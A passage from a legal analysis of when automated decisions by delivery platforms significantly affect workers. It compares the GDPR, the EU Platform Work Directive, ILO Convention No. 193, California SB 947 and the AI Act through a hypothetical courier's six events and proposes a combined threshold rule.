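She also has to identify the decision. If the platform lowers her personal rate once, she can point to one decision that costs her €36 every four weeks. If its software prices each order separately and now offers her 15 cents less on average, the platform can say that it made 240 decisions, each worth a few cents. Her loss is identical, but a test that looks at each decision alone would protect her only in the first case. It would reward the platform for choosing the method that she finds harder to follow. (If managers cut the rate for every courier, she may have no automated decision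 about her to challenge at all.)

The Amsterdam appeal suggests a way around this. Drivers asked about the system that calculated their fares, and the court found that calculating prices met the test. It did not require them to point to a single fare that had seriously harmed them. On that approach, the courier could rely on the pricing system's effect on her earnings.

A fixed percentage threshold could miss small cuts that add up. Suppose the law set the threshold at 5% of earnings and the platform made three cuts of 3.3%, a few months apart. Each cut would fall below the threshold, but together they would take 9.7% of her pay, or about €104 every four weeks.

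Adding up effects needs a limit, though, or any decision could eventually count as significant. The four-minute detour in event (a) is trivial, but four extra minutes on each of her 240 orders would add up to 16 hours. A workable test might add up the effects of the same setting or pricing rule over a fixed period, such as four weeks, and treat successive changes to it as one change. This would combine the three pay cuts and exclude an isolated detour.

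### Who judges, and who has to prove it

Even with a well-chosen measure, the platform is the first to judge whether its own decision was significant. When the courier asks why her hours have fallen, the platform can reply that a booking slot is a minor matter, and she gets no explanation unless she takes the dispute further.

Defenders of the standard can answer that somebody has to apply any legal test first, and that a regulator or court can correct the company later. The Dutch fine against Uber shows that applying the test wrongly can be expensive. But correction is slow. According to Hiessl, the French data protection authority referred claims against Uber dating from June 2020 onwards to its Dutch counterpart. The Dutch fine came in August 2026. A platform that expects only one courier in a thousand to persist for that long may find it cheaper to refuse them all.

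The other problem is that the courier may need the explanation to prove the effect that would entitle her to one. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019), a paper on how computer systems conflict with the GDPR, reports a group of Oxford researchers' argument that the law falls short of a right to an explanation, partly because people must first demonstrate significant consequences. The drivers' associations made a related complaint after the 2021 judgments. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, they objected that the court had left workers to prove that a decision was automated before a company had to be open about it.

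A variation on event (b) shows the difficulty. Suppose the courier's pay varies with distance and demand instead of being a flat €4.50, so that individual orders typically fall about €1 above or below the average (a standard deviation of €1). The software then lowers her average by 15 cents. She compares 240 orders from before the change with 240 from after it. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 15 cents, in either direction, about one time in ten. She has reason to suspect a change but only weak evidence of one. The platform knows whether it changed the formula, but it can say that she simply had shorter trips that month.

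She could, for example, pool her records with other couriers who had the same cut. With ten couriers, a 15-cent gap across 2,400 orders on each side would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Worker Info Exchange has encouraged workers to request their data and consider contributing it to a shared data trust, which could make such comparisons possible. Pooling works best when the software treats many couriers alike, and helps much less if the software lowered only one courier's pay.

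She could also ask for her personal data, since that right does not depend on the decision having a significant effect. Eurofound's *District Court of Amsterdam* reports that the 2021 Ola ruling gave drivers access to the information behind their earnings profiles and fraud scores but did not order Ola to explain the logic of those systems. With similar data, the courier might discover that the platform had recorded two late deliveries that were not hers, but she would still not know how much they counted towards her booking slot.

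The most promising answer is to change what each side must prove. In the deactivation appeal, the drivers presented the facts they could know and Uber had to rebut them. That ruling concerned human involvement, so a court would have to extend the approach to the question of effect, but the same reasons apply well there. The courier can show that her slot moved on a certain date and that her hours then fell from 25 to 18. The platform holds the records that could show another cause, such as fewer orders in her area. If it doesn't show one, a court could accept that the new slot caused the loss. The "potential" test in the guidelines would also help her, since a system that decides when she may book work can clearly affect how much work she gets.

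### Whether to leave the standard open

The best argument for general words is that they can cover practices nobody had thought of when the law was written. EU lawmakers used "significantly" in 1995, long before ride-hailing apps, and the same word later covered upfront pricing and fraud scores without an amendment. It could also cover less visible practices. Hiessl mentions that Ola silently stopped offering rides to some drivers it suspected of fraud. Their accounts stayed open, so a rule limited to suspensions and deactivations might not have protected them, but a court that looks at effects can see that they had lost their work.

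An open standard also excludes minor decisions. Without any threshold, the courier could demand a review of each of her 240 fares and every route between them, leaving reviewers less time for someone whose account had been closed. This is a good reason to have a threshold, but a weaker reason to leave it vague. A platform could explain every fare briefly with little effort and keep human reviewers for larger complaints.

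The Amsterdam courts, however, reached opposite results on several of the same systems within about two years. The drivers who benefited had the support of associations and lawyers. A courier on her own has to decide whether to spend months disputing €36 without knowing how a court would rule, and a platform that wants to comply has no clear rule to build into its software. The standard is clearest for closed accounts, which almost any rule would cover, and least certain for ordinary changes to pay and hours.

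It therefore seems more useful for a law to list the working conditions that settle common cases and to keep general words for unforeseen ones. The UK's 2025 Act allows something similar, since ministers can make regulations stating that a particular kind of decision does, or does not, have a similarly significant effect. They could confirm that losing a booking slot counts, though a later government could use the same power to reverse that.

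## Defining significance by a list of working conditions

Article 2(1)(i) of the European Union's Platform Work Directive defines automated decision-making systems as those that take or support "decisions that significantly affect persons performing platform work", and then lists eight kinds of decision after the words "in particular". Those words make the list illustrative, so decisions it does not name can also count. Because the list includes working conditions such as earnings, a courier can start from one of those before she has to argue about percentages.

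### The eight kinds of decision

The examples here are invented, but each fits one of the kinds that the definition names.

- Recruitment. Software turns down an application because the platform already has enough couriers in the district. Article 11 does not help an applicant who never gets in, but someone who already delivers meals for the platform, and whom the software refuses for grocery deliveries, has a better claim.
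- Access to work assignments and their organisation. Access is about whether a courier gets an order or a booking slot at all. Organisation is about how she carries the order out, for example when the app combines two orders into one trip or changes her route.
- Earnings, including the price of a single assignment. The app offers €4.35 for an order, or withholds a weekly bonus. (The European Commission named bonuses in 2021 among the decisions that workers most need to understand.)
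- Safety and health. The app allows 15 minutes for a delivery of 5 km. If the courier spends three of them waiting at the restaurant, she has to average 25 km/h, traffic lights included.
- Working time. Software cancels a Friday shift two hours before it starts.
- Access to training. The app opens a food safety course only to couriers with high ratings, and the supermarkets on the platform accept only couriers who have taken it.
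- Promotion or its equivalent. Couriers seldom have a job ladder to climb, but software may move them up to a "gold" tier that books earlier.
- Contractual status, including the restriction, suspension or termination of an account. Software recommends that the platform let a courier's contract lapse, or locks her out of the app.

The listed kinds of working conditions overlap. The later booking slot in event (c) affects the courier's access to assignments, her working time and her earnings, and any one of these effects is enough for the decision to count as significant.

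### How the list grew

The Commission's 2021 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)762* (2024), had a shorter list: access to assignments, earnings, occupational safety and health, working time, promotion and contractual status. The European Parliament proposed three additions, and all three were kept. Training and the "equivalent" of promotion appear in a 2024 compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments.

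| Item | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2022 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Organisation of assignments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Price of a single assignment | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Access to training | No | No | Yes |
| "Equivalent" of promotion | No | No | Yes |

The addition about prices probably matters most to the courier. "Earnings" alone might already have covered the price of an order, but a platform could have replied that the word means her income over a week or a month, which one price barely changes. The addition makes that reply much weaker. In event (b), the platform might present its 15-cent cut as 240 separate pricing decisions, but the definition mentions decisions of exactly that size.

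### What counts as restricting an account

"Restriction" is the widest word in the list. According to recital 46, it covers "any limitation" on how far a person can use the account to work, such as reduced access to the account itself or to assignments. The recital sets no minimum length or loss. The courier's 48-hour lockout in event (e) is therefore at least a restriction, even if the platform calls it a security check. A setting that stops her from accepting orders from one restaurant after it has complained about her is also a restriction.

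Read literally, the recital also covers event (c), because a later booking slot limits the assignments she can get. The platform would have strong reasons to resist this reading, because a human must take any decision to restrict an account, and the platform must give written reasons for it without being asked.

The recital could arguably be read more narrowly. It begins with platforms that restrict a person's account instead of formally ending the relationship, which suggests that it covers measures against an individual that work a little like a dismissal. Any booking system has to put somebody last, so a court could reasonably find a restriction where software moves a courier back because of a fraud flag, but not where she is last because the platform rotates slots among all its couriers. If the court found no restriction, she would lose the extra protections, but the list would still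 cover her slot because it affects her access to assignments.

### Two readings of "in particular"

Suppose a park bans "dogs that frighten children, in particular large dogs". A warden could defend turning away every large dog, or turning away large dogs only if they frighten children.

Article 2(1)(i) has the same ambiguity. On a categorical reading, any decision that affects a listed condition is significant by definition, so the 15-cent cut counts because it affects earnings. On a threshold reading, the list only shows where significant decisions are likely to occur, and the courier must still show that the cut affects her significantly. Wray (2026), in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for trade unions, observes that the threshold is "not defined explicitly" and suggests using the list as a point of reference, which is compatible with either reading.

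A change in the drafting favours the categorical reading. The 2021 proposal covered decisions that "significantly affect" working conditions and listed examples of those conditions, so a decision had to affect a worker's earnings, for example, to a significant degree. The final text instead lists the decisions themselves, as "decisions affecting" recruitment, earnings and other matters, and does not repeat "significantly".

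This change may have been only grammatical. The 2021 wording was about employees' working conditions, but the final definition protects everyone who performs platform work, so the drafters had to attach the list to something else. Recital 44 is also weaker evidence than it appears. It repeats the list with "affect" instead of "significantly affect", but it explains the duty to inform workers about automated systems, which covers insignificant decisions anyway.

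The threshold reading draws support from three provisions that drop the threshold altogether and apply to automated decisions that affect people "in any manner":

- Article 7(3), on the bans on processing certain data, such as data on a worker's emotional state;
- Article 9(1)(c), on telling workers which categories of decision the platform automates;
- Article 12(4), on the health and safety of platform workers who are employees.

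Potocka-Sionek notes that the data bans therefore cover even systems that affect people only slightly. Wray adds that a platform cannot leave a type of decision out of its disclosures by calling it insignificant. Lawmakers clearly knew how to omit a threshold, so the word "significantly" in Article 2(1)(i) should have some effect.

But it also matters under the categorical reading, because it still applies to decisions that are not on the list. If software blocks the courier from a chat where couriers exchange advice, she cannot easily point to a listed condition, so she would have to show that losing the chat affects her significantly.

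The wording seems to support the categorical reading slightly better. That reading would also ease a problem the Commission noted in 2021, when court cases had shown how hard it was to tell significant decisions from others. The threshold reading would leave much of that problem in place. Courts have had little chance so far to choose between the two. National parliaments could settle the matter by stating that listed decisions always count as significant, because Article 26 lets them adopt rules more favourable to platform workers.

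### A significant system or a significant decision

The dispute over "in particular" may matter less than it seems. The definition describes systems, and Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation for "any decision" that such a system takes or supports. Workers can also request a review of the same decisions. If a platform uses a system for decisions that significantly affect people, Article 11 does not require the disputed decision to be significant as well.

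Suppose a single dispatch program chooses which courier gets each order and which route she takes. Withholding orders from a courier for a week clearly affects her significantly, so the program meets the definition even on the threshold reading. Article 11, as worded, then also covers the four-minute detour in event (a).

The drafting history suggests that the negotiators deliberately left the limit to "significant" decisions out of the final Article 11. In the 2021 proposal, the word "significantly" appeared both in the description of the systems and in the article on review. The European Parliament kept the limit in its own version of that article. In June 2023, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) still referred to human review of "significant decisions". Six months later, a note from the Council's presidency, which led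 the talks for the governments, described the agreed right without that limit. Since all three institutions started with the limit and dropped it in negotiations, a court would need a good reason to put it back.

Recital 54 offers a possible reason, since it still mentions "review of significant decisions", though the phrase may be left over from earlier drafts. Recital 54 is about self-employed people, whereas recital 49, which explains the right to review, has no such limit. A recital also cannot take away a right that an article clearly gives. A court that found it absurd to review a detour could still rely on recital 54, but doing so would narrow the article.

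A platform might instead split its software into separate programs for dispatch, pricing, fraud detection and routing, and argue that the routing program never decides anything important. It could argue this because the Directive has no rule on where one system ends and another begins, but the argument would often fail on the facts. If the routing program's estimate of travel time feeds into the price of an order or a penalty for lateness, the program supports decisions about earnings. If it sends cyclists along a fast road with no cycle lane, it affects their safety.

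The same definition helps to determine which businesses the Directive covers, because a business counts as a digital labour platform only if it uses an automated decision-making system or an automated monitoring system. The Council's presidency insisted on this condition. According to the Council's 2023 document, the condition leaves out firms, mostly small ones, that use only "very basic electronic means such as a website". Under a strict reading of "significantly", few more businesses would fall outside the Directive in practice, because the definition of monitoring systems has no such threshold. Wray points out that even a GPS tracker can count as a monitoring system.

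### The courier's six events under both readings

The table assumes that software took or supported each decision, and asks whether the decision itself would be significant.

| Event | Listed condition | Categorical reading | Threshold reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Longer route | Organisation of assignments | Yes | No, four minutes is trivial |
| (b) Lower pay per order | Earnings, price of single assignments | Yes | Arguable, at 3.3% of earnings with no end date |
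| (c) Later booking slot | Access to assignments, working time | Yes | Very probably, at 28% of earnings |
| (d) Unpaid delivery | Earnings | Yes | Probably, despite the small sum |
| (e) Locked account | Restriction or suspension of the account | Yes | Probably, although it lasts only 48 hours |
| (f) Closed account | Termination of the account | Yes | Yes |

The readings clearly give different results only for the detour and the pay cut. For the €12 and the lockout, recital 49 supports the courier even on the threshold reading. It states that certain decisions are likely to have "particularly significant negative effects", especially on potential earnings, and then names refusals of payment and restrictions of an account. It would be odd for a court to hold that a decision of a kind likely to have such effects was not significant.

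If "any decision" in Article 11 is read literally, all six events qualify, provided that the program responsible for each one makes some significant decisions. That is easy to show for programs that set pay, allocate slots or close accounts. That requirement could decide the outcome only for the detour. If the platform routes its couriers with a separate program that has no real influence on pay, safety or discipline, the courier would need the categorical reading to get an explanation.

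### What the list makes easier

If a list defines significance, the courier can start from what a decision is about, without having to prove how badly it affects her. On this categorical reading, she can ask why the software set the price of an assignment at €4.35, even if she doesn't know whether the software has lowered her average pay.

A platform can also build a list of conditions into its software. Its engineers can tag each automated action with the condition it affects and give workers a way to request an explanation of any tagged action.

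Potocka-Sionek makes a similar point about another part of the Directive. The Commission had proposed a general ban on processing personal data not "strictly necessary" for the contract. The final text replaced this with specific prohibitions, which in Potocka-Sionek's view adds to legal certainty and makes the rules easier to apply.

The platform is still the first to judge whether software supported a decision and whether an unlisted effect was significant, and it can deny either. But these disputes are narrower, and the courier can check the platform's answers. The platform must disclose every category of automated decision that affects workers in any manner, so she can search the disclosure for decisions about pay or shifts that the platform has failed to treat as reviewable.

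### Millions of reviewable prices

A list of working conditions classifies decisions by subject rather than by how much they matter. Almost everything a delivery app does concerns assignments, pay or time. If all of it is reviewable, the threshold excludes hardly anything, and the number of reviewable decisions becomes enormous.

Each of the courier's 240 orders involves at least an offer, a price and a route, which makes 720 decisions in four weeks. A platform with 10,000 couriers like her would make 7.2 million decisions in the same period. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each one, the work would take 600,000 hours, which would require 3,750 full-time reviewers working 160 hours every four weeks.

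No platform has to do that, because a review starts with a request. If couriers disputed one decision in a thousand, they would make 7,200 requests. At 15 minutes each, these would take 1,800 hours, or the work of about 11 people. If couriers disputed one in a hundred, the platform would need about 112 people. These request rates are invented, but they show that the workload depends much more on how often couriers ask for a review than on how many decisions they can dispute.

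A determined group of couriers could still send requests in bulk. Potocka-Sionek notes that the GDPR gives organisations some protection against "manifestly excessive" requests for data, and Article 11 contains no such clause. The platform's best protection may be recital 49, which allows for an explanation of "a set of decisions". If 10,000 couriers ask about the same change in the pricing formula, the platform can investigate the formula once and apply the result to each courier's orders. It would still owe each courier a reply that fits their case, but it would not have to repeat most of the work.

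Individual requests for review are also a poor way to find some errors. A formula that underpays every order by two cents may never provoke a complaint. Article 10 separately requires platforms to evaluate the impact of individual automated decisions at least every two years. Wray reports that a Commission expert group suggested evaluating representative samples, since nobody could evaluate every decision. Sampling can find the two-cent error, while requests for review can help find isolated errors, such as a wrong distance recorded for one order.

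Another answer is that the Directive grades its protections by seriousness, though not when determining which decisions are covered. Workers can get an explanation of any decision by a qualifying system on request, and for a smaller group of decisions the platform must give written reasons without being asked. Explaining a detour might take one sentence about a closed road. Excluding such trivial decisions would save the platform little work, and it would bring back the argument about which decisions are trivial.

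Dividing decisions into groups, however, can mean treating similar ones differently. Potocka-Sionek criticises the Directive for this, citing Article 9, which requires platforms to disclose their grounds for refusing payment but not for changing a rate of pay. The courier would know in advance why the platform might withhold €12, but not why it might make a cut that costs her €36 every four weeks. A court could narrow this gap because the provision also covers decisions of "equivalent or detrimental effect", and a pay cut is detrimental. The gap doesn't affect the basic right to an explanation and a review, because both decisions concern earnings.

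### Ratings, rankings and complaints

Ratings, rankings and customer complaints shape much of platform work, but none is on the list. The Parliament's amendments would have required platforms to disclose more. One would have made them disclose how "ranking" worked, and another would have made them explain how they had evaluated a worker's behaviour wherever that evaluation supported a decision. The final definition leaves ranking out. On the categorical reading, a rating or complaint therefore matters when it leads to a decision about something on the list, such as a shift.

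The delay can hurt the courier. Suppose her rating, the average of her last 100 scores, is 4.80, and couriers need 4.75 to keep an early booking slot. A restaurant packs a drink badly, it spills, and the customer gives her one star. That score replaces a five, so her average falls to 4.76 and she keeps the slot. Three weeks later, one star from another customer replaces another five. Her average drops to 4.72 and she loses the slot.

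She can now ask for a review of the lost slot, and the reviewer should look at both scores, since together they caused the loss. But the drink spilled three weeks ago, so the restaurant may not remember it, and the customer has no reason to answer questions about it. She would have had a better chance disputing the score on the day she received it, but it had not yet affected any listed condition.

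Because the list is only illustrative, she can argue that a score with such consequences significantly affects her in its own right. The SCHUFA ruling gives this argument some support, since it treated a credit score as a decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. However, a single customer's rating is less like a credit score than the average the platform calculates from it. If one program both updates her average and allocates the slots, she can also rely on the words "any decision" in Article 11. The platform must also tell her the main parameters its systems use and how important each one is, so she should at least know that her rating affects her slot before she loses it.

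Rankings are easier to fit within the list, because access to assignments is a listed condition and a courier or freelancer ranked low usually gets less work. Wray reads recital 49 as covering the extreme case of "shadow-banning", in which a platform leaves someone's account open but offers them no work. The worker can then complain about the lack of a decision without identifying the ranking that caused it.

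It would be simpler for national laws to add ratings and rankings to the list. The courier could then contest the one-star score while people still remembered the delivery. This would probably add only a modest amount of work for platforms, since couriers have little reason to dispute a five-star score.

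## Closed lists, lists of outcomes and two-tier rules in other laws

Other laws are narrower than the Platform Work Directive, whose list covers almost everything a delivery app does. Some cover only a few grave outcomes, such as dismissal. Others cover whole areas of life, such as employment, but whether they apply may also depend on how serious the effect was.

### Two tiers in Convention No. 193

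Article 15(1) of Convention No. 193 separates the explanation from the review. Where an automated system generates a decision, the ILO text lets workers ask for two things:

- a written explanation of "significant decisions that adversely impact their working arrangements and access to work";
- a review, "as appropriate", of decisions that result in non-payment of an amount due, the suspension or deactivation of an account, or the end of the worker's employment or engagement.

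The right to an explanation therefore depends on an open standard, while the right to a review depends on a closed list of outcomes with no minimum loss, which leads to odd results. In event (d), the courier can ask for a review of her missing €12 because the article covers "any amount due". But she may have no right under it to an explanation, since €12 is a small sum and losing it hardly affects her access to work. Article 11 helps a little by requiring platforms to give workers accurate information about pay and deductions. In event (c), her later booking slot costs her about €300 every four weeks, or €3,900 a year, yet she can probably get only an explanation and not a review.

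If software generated all six decisions, the results would be roughly these:

| Event | Written explanation | Review |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Longer route | No | No |
| (b) Lower pay per order | Doubtful | No, unless the old rate was still due |
| (c) Later booking slot | Probably | Probably not |
| (d) Unpaid delivery | Doubtful | Yes |
| (e) Locked account | Probably | Yes, as a suspension |
| (f) Closed account | Yes | Yes |

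### "Working arrangements and access to work"

The doubt about event (b) comes partly from the word "and". If a decision must harm both the courier's working arrangements and her access to work, the 15-cent cut doesn't qualify, because she can still get as many orders as before. But "and" can also join alternatives, as on a sign offering reduced fares to children and pensioners, where a passenger only has to be one or the other.

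Article 13 of the Convention supports the stricter reading. It requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems affect their working conditions "or" their access to work, so the negotiators could have written "or" in the rule on explanations too. The drafting history also supports this reading. In a guide to the draft, the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC, 2025) proposed requiring an explanation for "any decision" that affects fundamental rights, working conditions or access to work. It presented only the reference to fundamental rights as its own addition, so the rest was probably already in the draft. The final text added "significant" and "adversely", changed "conditions" to the vaguer "arrangements", and changed "or" to "and".

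The comparison with Article 13 is weaker than it looks, however, because the committee agreed the substance of that article in 2025, while two negotiators settled Article 15 separately a year later. Under the stricter reading, if software moved all of the courier's shifts to the middle of the night but kept her at 25 hours a week, she could get no explanation, because her access to work had not shrunk. The looser reading seems better because it avoids this strange result. A court could also consult the French and Spanish versions, which have equal authority. A government can avoid the problem by writing "or" into its own law, since the Convention sets a minimum and states may give workers more.

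### "As appropriate" and employment status

The article does not specify who judges whether a review is "appropriate". It places its duties on states, so the natural reading is that each state decides, not each platform. A state might set a quick procedure for a missing €12 and a fuller one for a closed account. De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that states cannot use the same word, in another article, to dilute a right "until it loses practical meaning". De Stefano assisted the Workers' Group in the negotiations, so employers may not share this view.

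States must also take into account "the classification of status in employment", that is, whether a worker is an employee or self-employed. Bot Populi raises the concern that this could leave self-employed workers without the right. De Stefano answers that they have the right, and that status only affects how a state puts it into practice. The Convention's structure supports De Stefano's reading. It defines platform workers "regardless of" their status, and when it limits a protection to employees, as with the minimum wage, it does so expressly.

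A state could still give self-employed people a weaker version, such as a shorter explanation or a longer wait. That would suit the employers' side. Chambers' *Shaping the future of work*, an account from that side, describes how hard its delegation worked to make the Convention distinguish employment from self-employment. Its example was the minimum wage, where the distinction matters a great deal. It is harder to see why a self-employed courier should need less of an explanation when her account is closed.

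A state can also exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers altogether if they raise special problems of a substantial nature. It must first consult employers' and workers' organisations and then report its reasons to the ILO. Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention* (2026) had asked negotiators to delete this option, arguing that any exclusion would give platforms a loophole.

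### How Article 15 was negotiated

Governments will have to interpret words they had little part in choosing. According to De Stefano, the spokespersons for employers and workers negotiated Article 15 in private, in front of the committee's chair, as they did the articles on responsible use of automated systems and on deactivation. The record therefore does little to explain why "and" replaced "or", and De Stefano recommends relying mainly on the adopted text. The EU's member states supported the result, but in the European Union's *ILC114* (2026), a closing statement delivered on 11 June, they said they "deeply regret" a procedure that did not reflect social dialogue between governments, employers and workers.

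Employers objected to the convention covering automated management at all. MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu's *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, a note from a law firm that represents employers, reports that these provisions were "very heavily contested". One argument was that the ILO may regulate labour but not technology. This objection has some force against proposals that failed, such as the ITUC's demand that public authorities have access to a platform's source code. It is much weaker against Article 15, which concerns unpaid wages and lost jobs, because a worker can ask why she was not paid whether a clerk or a computer made the decision.

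Because the list of outcomes is closed, a platform can avoid a review by leaving the courier's account open but no longer offering her orders. De Stefano argues that "suspension" in the article on deactivation can include suspending an account's normal functioning, for example by hiding a worker from clients, and the same reading could apply to Article 15. But the ITUC had asked negotiators to add the word "restriction" to the deactivation article to cover such cases, and the final text omits it. De Stefano's reading is persuasive for a courier who gets no orders at all, but strained for one who still works 18 hours a week from a worse booking slot.

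The platform can also avoid review by changing how it pays. Suppose it lowers its guaranteed rate to €4.00 an order and adds a discretionary bonus of 50 cents. If it then withholds the bonus, it can argue that no amount was "due", so there is nothing to review. Privacy International had asked for human review of any decision that affects working conditions or access to work, which would have closed both gaps.

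### California's list of two outcomes

California's SB 947, which will make employers corroborate software output from July 2027, covers a shorter list of decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employees gain rights when an employer primarily uses an automated system to make "a disciplinary or termination decision". The employer must send the employee a written notice after the decision. Employees can also ask for a description of the data about them that the system primarily used.

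The bill was broader until late amendments narrowed it. It still covered "deactivation" in June 2026, when the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) analysed it. The late amendments removed that word, replaced "worker" with "employee", and required employers to hand over only a description of the data instead of a copy of the last twelve months' data. An earlier amendment had removed workers' right to sue, which leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

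Politics may explain the caution. According to SmarterArticles, Newsom vetoed a predecessor bill in October 2025, complaining that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses with harmless tools. Lawmakers had a wider formula available in California's inventory of high-risk systems in state agencies, which covers decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect", according to the California Assembly's *SB 947*, another committee analysis.

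SB 947 would probably not help the courier, because California generally treats app-based delivery drivers as contractors under Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020. If she were an employee, closing her account in event (f) would be a termination. The lockout and the unpaid €12 might count as discipline if her employer imposed them as punishments. The pay cut and the worse slot would be ordinary management decisions unless she could show they were disciplinary.

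The employer makes that judgment first, and it can avoid the law by relying less on the software. As CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains, the law also forbids employers to rely "solely" on a system to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several could argue that it relies on the system neither solely nor primarily. A union can also waive the law's protections in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit.

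An employer usually knows when it is dismissing someone, so a short list that includes dismissal lets a personnel department build the notice into its dismissal procedure without assessing how much the employee lost.

### Lists of areas of life

California's privacy regulations, completed in 2025, define a "significant decision" by its subject, such as lending, housing, education, healthcare, and work or pay. For work, the regulations list hiring, allocating work, compensation, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. They also cover independent contractors, at least for some of these decisions. Pay per assignment counts as compensation, so the 15-cent cut is on the list and the courier doesn't have to show that €36 is a lot of money.

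The regulations apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a platform can avoid them by having someone with the necessary knowledge and authority actually make the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must give people information about the technology and, in many cases, let them opt out, though a business can often offer an appeal to a human instead. According to its digest, SB 947 lets an employer who meets its notice requirements skip "substantially similar" provisions of other state laws, with some exceptions. Employers and regulators may disagree about how much of the privacy regulations this displaces.

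Colorado's 2024 statute on artificial intelligence, as originally passed, combined a list with an open standard. A "consequential decision" had to concern a listed subject, such as employment or housing, and have a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether, or on what terms, a person obtained it. Legislators postponed the statute in 2025, before its duties had applied, so the original wording is more useful as a model than as a guide to anyone's rights. The courier's loss of €36 might well be too small to count as a "material legal or similarly significant effect". She would also have to show that delivering for a platform was "employment".

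The EU's AI Act has a similar structure. Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, which at work include recruitment, decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, promotion and termination, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating performance. Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output, but only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. As Wolters Kluwer notes, the Act does not give every worker the Convention's sequence of explanation, challenge and review.

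The company that supplies the system first judges whether it is high-risk. It can decide that a listed system poses no significant risk because, for example, the system only performs a narrow procedural task. It cannot use that exemption for a system that profiles people, such as one that produces fraud scores. A platform could also replace AI with fixed rules written by its staff, which may fall outside the Act. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for Annex III systems until December 2027 at the latest.

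For SB 947, the table assumes that the courier is an employee; for the privacy regulations, that no person is involved; and for Article 86, that the software counts as AI.

| Event | SB 947 | California privacy regulations | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Longer route | No | Doubtful | No |
| (b) Lower pay per order | Only as a punishment | Yes | Arguable |
| (c) Later booking slot | Only as a punishment | Arguable for a contractor | Probably |
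| (d) Unpaid delivery | Only as a punishment | Probably | Arguable |
| (e) Locked account | Only as a punishment | Probably | Arguable |
| (f) Closed account | Yes | Yes | Probably |

### A mixed rule

A list of outcomes keeps the number of reviewable decisions small. On the platform with 10,000 couriers, software makes about 7.2 million decisions about orders every four weeks. If 2% of couriers had an account locked or a payment refused in that time, a list of those outcomes would cover 200 decisions. But it would not cover the later booking slot, which by its fifteenth week has cost the courier more than she used to earn in four weeks. A list of working conditions would cover the later slot from the first day, but it would also cover the 7.2 million decisions about orders.

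A law could combine the two. It could always allow a review when a platform refuses payment or restricts, suspends or closes an account. A restriction would count only if it was a measure against an individual, so an ordinary booking system wouldn't qualify. For everything else, the law could allow a review once the worker had lost a total of at least €50 or five hours to automated changes over any twelve weeks. These figures are illustrative, but they roughly match, since the courier earns €54 in five hours.

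Events (d), (e) and (f) would qualify at once under this rule. The later slot would qualify within a week, because she would lose seven hours. The pay cut costs her €9 a week, so it would qualify in the sixth week, when her loss reached €54. A single four-minute detour would never qualify, and neither would one a day, five days a week, which would add up to only four hours in twelve weeks. If the software added four minutes to each of her 60 weekly orders, she would pass five hours in the second week.

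A fixed sum is unfair to people who work less. A courier who delivers 12 orders a week loses only €21.60 over twelve weeks from the same 15-cent cut, though her pay has also fallen by 3.3%. The rule could therefore set the threshold at €50 or 3% of the previous twelve weeks' earnings, whichever is lower. She earned €648 in those weeks, so her threshold would be €19.44, and she would reach it in the eleventh week after the cut.

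As with a threshold of 5%, a platform could make several cuts that are each too small to qualify. Comparing each new rate with the rate at the start of the year would prevent this. For example, one cut of six cents an order would cost the full-size courier €43.20 over twelve weeks, and two would cost her €86.40.

The hardest problem is deciding which losses the software caused. If customers order 10% less in January, the courier loses €27 a week and her losses pass €50 in two weeks, although nobody has changed anything. The platform is in the best position to separate losses caused by lower demand from those caused by the software. It could apply the old pricing formula to her new orders and report the difference in pay. This works for a change in a formula, but it is less reliable for booking slots, because nobody knows which orders she would have received on the Friday evenings she missed.

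Even with good records, she would have to wait almost six weeks to dispute the pay cut, and evidence can disappear in that time. A better version would apply the threshold only to the review. She could then ask for an explanation as soon as software changed her pay or her access to work, as she can under the Directive. An early explanation would let her correct a wrong distance or a mistaken rating before the loss grew.

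## The explanation and the written statement of reasons

An explanation helps the courier correct a mistake only if it is detailed enough for her to find the mistake. If her booking slot moves because the platform has recorded someone else's late delivery as hers, the message "your performance score has changed" gives her nothing to check. The European Union's Platform Work Directive entitles her to three kinds of information, and a platform may be tempted to send her the most general kind when she asks about a particular decision.

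| | General information | Explanation | Written statement of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How a system works for everyone | One decision about her | One serious decision about her |
| When she gets it | By her first working day, before changes that affect her work, and on request | On request, "without undue delay" | Unasked, by the day the decision takes effect |
| Form | Written | Oral or written | Written |
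| Legal basis | Article 9 | Article 11(1) | Article 11(1) |

When a platform ranks couriers for booking slots, the general information might be that it uses ratings and cancellations, and that ratings count for more. An explanation to one courier would be that her average rating fell from 4.80 to 4.72 in March, when she needed 4.75. She needs both, because 4.72 means little until she knows the rule. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed legal experts the output of several standard explanation methods. The experts found the individual methods incomplete, and the study concluded that a mix of general and case-specific information was preferable.

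### What Article 11(1) requires

When the courier asks about a decision that the article covers, the platform must explain it in clear and plain language and "without undue delay", which has no fixed number of days. But a platform has at most two weeks to answer a request for review, which takes more work, so it would struggle to justify taking longer than that to explain a decision.

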